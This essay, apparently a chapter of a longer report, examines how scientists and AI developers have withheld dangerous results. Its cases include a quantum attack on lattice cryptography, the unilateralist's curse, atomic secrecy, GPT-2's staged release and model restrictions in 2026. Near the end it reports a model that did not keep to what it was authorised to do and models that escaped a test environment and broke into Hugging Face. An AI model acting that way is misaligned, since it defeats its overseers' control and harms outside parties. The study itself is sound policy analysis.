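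Specialists could tell from the title what kind of attack existed, but the title also misled them. On Monday, before he had seen the paper, Aaronson wrote on the basis of its title that some of the main forms of "post-quantum" encryption were not really post-quantum at all, though he added that the attack was impractical. After Anthropic published, he wrote in an update that the most important new information was the attack's steep dependence on the number of blocks (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). He now wrote that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone could improve that part.

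Anthropic released four papers on Monday night. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems and that it had tried and failed to extend the attack into a practical threat. According to its statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the work did lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. The CIRG published its assessment the same day.

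### Was the two-week silence worth it?

Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic had not published once the rumours began, since nothing was in imminent danger. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he complained that "random folks like me" had to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic in boardrooms and online, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

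The best defence of the delay is that somebody had to check the result, since an unchecked paper with the same title might well have caused a worse scare. In July Claude took about a week to develop an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. In November the reviewers had two weeks, and they used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost.

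That justifies holding back the papers, but Anthropic could probably have said sooner that it had a theoretical result that endangered no system in use. In its 2025 announcements, Project Zero similarly reveals that a flaw exists without explaining how it works. A cryptographer can do more with such a hint than most attackers can with the name of a product, but by the last weekend of November the hint was already public.

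The CIRG's verdict also deserves some scrutiny, because Anthropic had briefed several members privately. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards and so has an interest in their reputation. The CIRG lists 21 members and says they serve in a personal capacity. But Ryan, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, agreed with their main conclusion that no practical attack exists, and so did the three researchers who had reviewed the work and spoke anonymously to NPR.

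Much less is public about what else the AI companies have found. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the officials did not say which systems. They may have meant Anthropic's papers, or something still secret. The CIRG mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

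Failed attacks matter too, because people come to trust a scheme when capable attackers try to break it and cannot. Chris Peikert, a member of the CIRG, had asked AI companies on 20 November to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. He argued that without that information, people might needlessly abandon sound schemes. The group repeated the request in its assessment and asked how much effort the companies had put into each attempt.

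### What replaces a patch

Although NIST can revise a standard, nobody can repair a mathematical problem that turns out to be easier than it looked. NIST (2026) issued its own statement about the research on 3 December. Ryan had advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for the moment, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys was a greater risk than the attack.

The CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, typically so that an attacker has to break both. It wanted engineers to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly, and it wanted NIST to approve more alternatives, even less efficient ones. Organisations have to do nearly all of this before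 anyone finds a practical attack. Two days later, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged everyone to speed up the move.

The move to post-quantum cryptography will take years, far longer than a 90-day disclosure deadline allows. US government agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

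Replacing a broken scheme would not protect messages already copied, either. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read when they can, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If the November attack had been practical, publishing it would have exposed those stored messages to anyone with the means to run it. Keeping it secret would have protected the messages only until somebody else found or stole the method. Meanwhile, organisations that had not been told would have kept using the broken scheme for new messages.

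## Why does collective self-restraint tend to break down?

Unlike someone who finds a software flaw, scientists who want to hold back a dangerous result usually have nobody to hand the problem to, so they depend on every colleague who could publish the same result to stay silent. A single laboratory can break that silence, whether because it sincerely thinks publication is safe, expects someone else to publish first, or would gain more by publishing whatever the others do.

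### One mistaken laboratory is enough

Suppose several laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of n laboratories publishes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 23 per cent for 5 laboratories, 64 per cent for 20 and 99 per cent for 100.

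Collective self-restraint can break down even when everyone wants what is best for the world, because one person who overestimates the value of an action can go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and sets out a simple model of it. Each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about half.

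The hydrogen bomb is one example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the mechanism secret. Then the staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They thought the benefit of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the help that publication would give countries that wanted the bomb.

The percentages for 5, 20 and 100 laboratories assume that laboratories make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same expert, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of publication would stay at 5 per cent however many there were. Real scientists fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the danger is hard to see one time in ten, and each laboratory then independently has an even chance of missing it, but nobody misses it the rest of the time. Each laboratory still errs 5 per cent of the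 time, but the chance that at least one of twenty publishes is only about 10 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity". People who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this:

- **Share data and reasoning before deciding.** This may settle the disagreement, but it is risky when the information is itself the hazard.
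- **Discount your own judgment.** You assume that you are the most optimistic person in the group and ask whether you would still go ahead. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents only if it exceeds 1.
- **Defer to the group.** You keep your opinion but follow a law, a custom or a majority vote. If you cannot consult the others, you imagine how they would vote. The authors' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought".

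Majority voting greatly reduces errors if laboratories make mistakes independently. If five laboratories each err 5 per cent of the time, a majority of them errs about 0.1 per cent of the time. "The Unilateralist's Curse" cites the biologists' halt of 1974 as a case where a field created a procedure for deciding together. It also suggests that the screening journals adopted in 2003 may have helped to lift the curse, but that example is weaker because each editor still decided alone.

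Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars in past centuries were often far too deferential, so the curse may have done some good by offsetting this deference. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes their concession that many who defied their peers were right.

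There is also some evidence that conformity harms research. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) modeled scientists who learn from one another and found that a tendency to conform generally led to worse scientific outcomes. The slogan about defying in thought is only a partial answer, since scientists who give up certain experiments also stop producing evidence that might prove the majority wrong. The case for deferring to the majority is strongest when a mistake can't be undone, as is usually true of publication.

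The outcome also depends on who votes. If only laboratories able to do an experiment take part, the vote excludes those that thought it was a bad idea and never learned how to do it.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is a mistake to think the unilateralist's curse affects every group of agents. This is consistent with the original paper, in which agents who correct for their position largely avoid the curse. But to make that correction, they must know roughly how many others face the same choice, and a laboratory with a secret result often doesn't know.

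The same arithmetic makes it hard to organise a pact that needs unanimous consent. If each of ten groups has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only 35 per cent.

### How much trust does a pact need?

Laboratories that all recognise a danger may still publish if they do not trust one another. The table gives a laboratory's payoffs, which count everything it cares about, including credit, money and safety.

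| | All the others hold back | At least one other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **This laboratory holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This laboratory publishes** | 3 | 2 |

Laboratories do best if they all withhold dangerous findings. But a laboratory that stays silent while another publishes gains nothing, because the danger arises anyway and the other laboratory gets the credit.

Let q be the probability a laboratory assigns to all the others holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4q and publishing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is at least as good as publishing only if 4q ≥ q + 2, so the laboratory must see at least a two-thirds chance that all the others will hold back.

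A two-thirds chance that everyone else will hold back is harder to reach in a large field. If ten others decide independently, each must be about 96 per cent likely to hold back, because 0.96 to the tenth power is about two-thirds. With only two others, 82 per cent is enough. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, using a model in which cooperation spreads or dies out over time. In their model, cooperation was more likely in smaller groups, when it required little sacrifice and people thought the risk of failure was high.

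Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Cooperating and hunting alone are both stable outcomes, because hunters do best by doing what they expect the others to do.

If publishing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory does better by publishing, whether the others hold back (5 against 4) or publish (2 against 0). No level of trust is then enough to make holding back the better choice, even though every laboratory would prefer universal silence, worth 4, to universal publication, worth 2.

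Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust. The other four correspond to numbers in the table:

- a large shared gain if everyone cooperates (a higher 4)
- a small loss for a company that cooperates when others do not (a higher 0)
- a small gain from exploiting others' restraint (a lower 3 or 5)
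- heavy losses for everyone if nobody cooperates (a lower 2)

### How credit, money and verification change the game

A laboratory that keeps its promise of silence while another publishes can lose credit for its discovery. A certificate of priority, like the ones Szilard proposed, lets the silent laboratory prove that it made the discovery first. If that raises its payoff from 0 to 1, it needs only a one-half chance that the others will hold back, instead of two-thirds, to justify staying silent. But if the payoff for publishing alone is 5, publishing is still better whatever the others do, even with the certificate. Joliot's team may have been in that position in 1939, because it wanted publicity as well as priority.

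Money is usually the main reason the payoff for going alone rises above 4. Askell and colleagues explain that the first company to market may patent what it has built, make it hard for customers to switch, and hire scarce talent before its rivals do. They also concede that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of a particular field, companies may be racing for an advantage that doesn't exist, and showing them this would make restraint easier.

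Funders can reduce the gain from going alone by taking money away from anyone who does. A penalty worth 2 lowers the payoff from going alone from 5 back to 3, so trust matters again. Companies find it harder to penalise one another, partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

A penalty also has to be likely enough to matter. If a penalty of 4 falls on a violator with probability v, going alone yields 5 − 4v on average. At v = ½ that is 3, but if v is below one-quarter, going alone still yields more than 4. A published paper is visible to anyone, while a forbidden experiment may leave no public trace, so agreements to stop research need inspection far more than agreements to stop publishing. Nobody inspected laboratories during the halt of 1974, but according to Issues in Science and Technology, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later called for regular inspections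 of recombinant DNA laboratories, which went beyond the federal requirements.

Participants can also make promises that depend on what others do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes these conditional commitments from unconditional ones, and commitment devices that one party can use alone from those that need several parties' consent. For example, a laboratory might promise to hold back only after nine named rivals have signed the same promise. It then risks nothing while the organisers collect signatures, but a rival could still sign and cheat.

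### Doubting the danger until it is too late

In both games, every laboratory agrees that silence would be best, but real scientists often disagree about that. Suppose publishing a result does 1 unit of good, but also 20 units of harm if the feared danger is real. Withholding it is then right if the danger is more than 5 per cent likely to be real. If one careful scientist puts that probability at 3 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, the first will publish and the second will withhold, even if they trust each other completely. The influenza researchers who paused their H5N1 experiments in 2012 still maintained that the work was safe.

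It can be hard to tell whether a scientist's doubts about restraint are honest or just convenient. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest when they resisted secrecy, because the discoveries in question were their own. Bohr's objection was more clearly one of principle, since he thought science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes.

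Evidence that settles such a disagreement tends to arrive late. Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of it independently in 1934. According to Ord, nobody else did in the next few years. When news of fission became public in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of one another. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

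Before nuclear fission was reported in January 1939, Szilard could have persuaded few physicists to give anything up over the risk of a chain reaction that nobody knew how to start. The discovery made the danger easier to explain, but it also led the physicists he needed to persuade to think of a chain reaction themselves.

### Somebody else finds it

Even a perfectly kept secret lasts only until someone outside the pact makes the same discovery. Suppose a single laboratory would take five years on average to find a withheld result, with the same small chance of success every week. If ten such laboratories search independently, the first will find it after six months on average. With twenty, the average falls to three months.

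Scientists who withhold an idea can't know whether they will delay others by weeks or by years. German physicists reached Turner's idea about plutonium within two months of him, and British physicists reached it early in 1941. But the Americans went two years without realising that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them. Soviet physicists considered only reactors with uranium mixed evenly through the moderator, the material that slows neutrons, and wrongly concluded that natural uranium would not work. They discovered a better arrangement only in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium.

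Other scientists may also overlook a published result. Soviet physicists correctly judged graphite's value as a moderator and published their finding in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but according to Ord, the Germans did not appear to notice. This weakens the claim that Fermi's carbon figure would have changed the war if Columbia had published it, though one from a laboratory as prominent as Fermi's might have attracted more attention.

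Some facts are almost impossible to keep from a determined rival. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb was feasible, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work. The explosion over Hiroshima revealed that secret, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

Trying to withdraw published information can draw attention to it. The US government's 1945 history of the Manhattan Project accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. Officials cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the missing sentence and realised that the problem mattered.

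### States outside the pact

A pact can fail because its members think a state outside it might pursue the research, even if that state never does. If a laboratory in the stag hunt sees an even chance that a foreign government's scientists will go ahead, it can assign universal restraint a probability of at most one-half, below the two-thirds it needs, however reliable its own colleagues are.

Otto Frisch, who helped show in 1940 that a uranium bomb was practical, later said he had not dropped the subject because Britain was at war, the idea was "reasonably obvious", and some German scientists had very probably had it too. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would not succeed. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what scientists knew at the time, but it led them to help build a weapon to counter one that did not exist.

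Joseph Rotblat's restraint ended in the same way. In 1939 he realised that fission might make a bomb possible and decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues. George P. Thomson was already working on uranium, so Bostrom and colleagues give Rotblat too much credit when they write that he triggered Britain's bomb project.

In 1944 Bohr tried to persuade the Western allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. By Ord's account, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord thinks the allies would have lost little by trying it, because Soviet spies already had the information.

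States can make agreements with more force than a scientists' pact, but they have to pay for monitoring. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause in AI development between two rival countries. In the example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so the leader has 12 months to notice a secret advance and respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years the follower could catch up in under six months. As the time to respond shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to deter cheating.

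In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan assumed the payoffs and took several other numbers from a scenario, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. But the example shows how an agreement could collapse without any loss of goodwill, because cheating had become faster.

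### What comparative studies have found

Several researchers have looked for conditions that help restraint succeed. In April 2021 Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, compared six attempts by scientists or companies to control a risky technology with little government involvement. Loke found five factors that seemed to help:

- The risk was prominent in people's minds.
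- Governments looked likely to step in if nobody else acted.
- The field was small.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, supported the effort.
- So did some eminent scientists.

Loke rated the physicists of 1939–40 and the biologists of the 1970s as the most successful, and they had nearly all of these advantages. Companies that make DNA to order also had several. Four of them controlled 80 per cent of the market, and large pharmaceutical companies pressed them to screen customers and orders. After the DNA companies agreed on standards, the US government published its own, which Loke describes as weaker than either private version. Loke links the failure of efforts in nanotechnology to the lack of an obvious threat.

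In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft and weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Maas concludes that some technologies that look inevitable are not. His cases are weaker evidence about pacts among scientists, because in most of them a government or one of its agencies stopped its own project, and cost was often among the reasons.

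Maas also identifies features of a technology that seem to have made it easier for one party to stop alone: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profit along the way, control by a single institution, or public dislike. He thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI.

Studies of the atomic bomb are more cautious about what scientists achieved. *New report* (2015), the AI safety institute MIRI's summary of a study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. Ord credits the atomic scientists with great foresight and some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall".

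### Testing the conditions

The table rates seven attempts at restraint on Loke's five factors. It also rates whether going alone would bring only a small gain, a factor that Askell and colleagues consider important. The ratings are rough, and several could reasonably be reversed.

| Attempt | Danger widely accepted | State likely to step in | Small field | Journals or funders on board | Eminent backers | Little to gain by breaking it | Did it hold? |
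|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for seven months |
| Cryptography papers, 1981 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a year |
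| Gene-edited children, 2015 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | So far |

Eminent backers were clearly not enough to secure restraint, since He Jiankui edited embryos despite them. Cryptographers in the 1980s did not comply with calls for restraint even under the threat of government action, while physicists complied in 1940 without that threat. Restraint was easier in a small field, but the physicists' attempt in 1939 failed even though their field was small.

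The factor that best fits the outcomes is having little to gain by breaking the agreement, which was true in all four attempts that held and none of the three that failed. Full support from journals or funders fits almost as well. But once an agreement has held, it is easy to decide that nobody had much reason to break it, so a fair test would rate each case before anyone knew the result. The agreement on mirror bacteria has hardly been tested.

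The two fission cases make the most useful comparison because they involved many of the same people, the same discovery and the same American journal. Loke treats them as one effort, but separating them shows that a small field and a cooperative editor were not enough to secure restraint in 1939. The war had changed several other things by 1940, so even this comparison cannot show what was decisive.

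### The successes nobody hears about

These seven cases are a small, non-random sample, limited to attempts that left letters, papers or public quarrels behind. When a scientist drops a dangerous idea without telling colleagues, historians have no record of it. Rotblat's silence in 1939 would also be unknown if he had never spoken of it. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists stayed silent for similar reasons.

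The historical record could badly understate how often secrecy succeeds. If scientists kept 60 of 100 dangerous results secret, historians would learn of all 40 failures, because those results came out, but might learn of only six successes. The success rate would then look like 6 out of 46, or 13 per cent, instead of 60 per cent. Maas makes a similar point about technologies, since an abandoned weapon usually ends up as a footnote.

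We can also overcount successes. An agreement that someone secretly broke looks like one that held. Soviet military laboratories, for example, could have broken the 1974 halt without anyone knowing. Some of the hidden successes may have involved research that was never dangerous or would not have worked.

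## What have AI researchers withheld, and for how long did it matter?

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. OpenAI said publicly what it was withholding and why, so anyone could measure how long the restriction lasted. About six months later, two master's students rebuilt the model and put it online. AI companies now withhold far more capable systems, and outsiders still tend to catch up within months.

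### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text, so it can continue any passage a user types. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI said it withheld the trained model out of concern about "malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. At first OpenAI also withheld the code and the training dataset, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

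The release took nine months:

- **February 2019:** the smallest model, with 124 million parameters.
- **May:** 355 million parameters, plus sample texts from all four models to help researchers build detectors.
- **August:** 774 million parameters, plus a template contract for laboratories that want to share unreleased models.
- **November:** the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

Between release stages, OpenAI let four research organisations study the larger models under agreed terms. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

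OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but a detector with that accuracy could still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine writing, and one article in a hundred is machine-written. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. At 99.9 per cent, about one flag in eleven would be wrong in this example.

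By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers of similar models held back their larger versions too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students at Brown University, went ahead, though they had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. It argued that secrecy was pointless because so many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. The students had tried several times to reach OpenAI's team without success, while OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other groups had got. This is close to the situation behind the unilateralist's curse.

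OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, though it admitted that it could not see everything and that capable groups could build their own. Solaiman and colleagues thought the delay had mainly hindered people with little or moderate skill. They also found that people in online forums had discussed misusing the model mostly because of the publicity around its launch, so OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard. This discussion had declined by mid-May.

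The uneventful release of GPT-2 doesn't show whether the delay worked. The extra months may have helped people prepare, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to matter. Cost also soon stopped being a barrier to copying it. Willison (2024) described a method for training the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20, though OpenAI never withheld that version.

Staged release also gives the developer power over its critics, because testers may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the testers instead. A developer can lose control of the schedule, too. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

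### The publication norms of 2020 and 2021

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, whose partners include AI companies and research groups, tried to turn such experiments into common practice. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

- **Researchers** should report more about a paper's contribution, purpose, possible consequences and use of computing power, and should make it normal to discuss consequences.
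- **Research leaders** should review consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harmful ones.
- **Conferences and journals** should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for judging risk.

None of the six specifies when a researcher should withhold a result, because the authors had found too much disagreement. Some researchers did not consider the consequences of their work part of their job at all.

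The NeurIPS conference had already tested one of these ideas by requiring a statement of broader impact in every paper submitted in 2020. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 per cent of authors effectively opted out, as did 25 per cent of those with theoretical papers. Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer, while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337. Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms, which is unsurprising when the same paper has to impress reviewers.

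The conference's ethics review had more force. Reviewers could flag papers, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers reached the advisers. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

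NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist. NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist in its handbook for authors and tells authors to consider possible harms, but not in a separate section. It expects safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse and refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics review continues, and in May NeurIPS (2026) advertised for volunteers to assess up to five papers each. Language researchers who submit through ACL Rolling Review fill in a checklist based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

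These rules apply only to people who submit papers. A company can describe a new model on its own website, or say nothing about it, without a conference's approval.

### Why the rule for software flaws may not fit

OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using another computer-security term for coordinated disclosure. Gokaslan, one of the critics who also drew on computer security, objected that researchers often withhold details of a software flaw for only about a month, far less than OpenAI's delay.

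In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argued that both sides had relied too heavily on the comparison. They asked whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent misuse.

How much withholding research hinders attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication is most useful to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. A scientific insight mainly helps a strong team that narrowly missed it. Working code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training.

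Defenders also need a remedy that works and that they can spread at reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet both conditions.

Many uses of AI exploit human habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Forgers can also train their systems to evade a detector, so even publishing a defence can help them.

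Master-key locks are a physical example of this. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. People in his field, computer security, expect to publish, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good answer to Gokaslan and Cohen in principle, but a group that is the only one to follow the advice may give up a publication without delaying the danger.

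They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", but they did not count cases. They also left out other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and public scrutiny, which could outweigh the harm.

Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* raised a related difficulty: there may be nobody to notify. Realistic fake videos, for example, exploit human eyesight, for which no company is responsible. The problem is smaller for AI that finds software flaws, because a researcher can report each flaw to the vendor, although patching the flaw doesn't remove the model's ability to find others.

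### Safety or commercial advantage?

The Partnership on AI also worried that a company might keep research secret to protect its intellectual property and call this responsibility. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) cites both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for leaving out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and the methods used to build the dataset and train the model. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

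In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, long known for publishing its research, had tightened its rules on doing so. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most other language models.

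A company's stated motive for withholding information is weak evidence, but outsiders can look at who would benefit from having that information. A criminal who wants GPT-4 to write fraudulent emails does not need to know what hardware OpenAI trained it on, but a competitor would find that very useful. A hostile government building its own model might too, so the safety reason has some merit, but the commercial reason explains more of what OpenAI left out.

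The DeepMind case offers clearer evidence. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the company had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse. It is hard to see a safety reason for that. The company also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That is more ambiguous, because a short delay could have given OpenAI time to fix them. All of this comes from unnamed staff, some of whom may have resented losing a publication.

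What a company gives up can also indicate its motive. Hiding a training method preserves an advantage, but refusing to sell a finished product forgoes revenue. Safety is the more believable motive when withholding loses the company money, when independent researchers can still examine the work, and when the company says what would end the restriction. OpenAI met much of this standard in 2019, before it had a large business to protect. By 2025 the major laboratories had turned from open research to products, according to more than a dozen people in the industry interviewed for CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. That shift would have made them more secretive even if nobody had worried about misuse.

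### What developers withheld in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted access to finished models, which is harder to explain by commercial advantage alone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, but gave access only to selected organisations for defensive work. Amodei later said that the company lost part of its lead by holding Mythos back until June.

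OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities. On 1 September it classed the model as its first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access gradually.

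This arrangement lets most customers use Astra for ordinary work, so OpenAI loses fewer sales than it would by withholding the whole model. But the protection depends on the refusals, so a user who gets around them, or anyone who steals the weights, has the same abilities as the testers.

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI itself described a delay, saying it needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards.

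Vetting customers does little about a model that exceeds its instructions, because even a trustworthy user may lose control of it. Keeping the model inside the company doesn't remove the danger either. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI had already acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson said in the same article that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

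By then, staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to a 24 November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some wanted to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which companies would offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

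OpenAI had already tried something similar in mathematics. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Physicists in 1940, by contrast, continued their research but did not publish the results.

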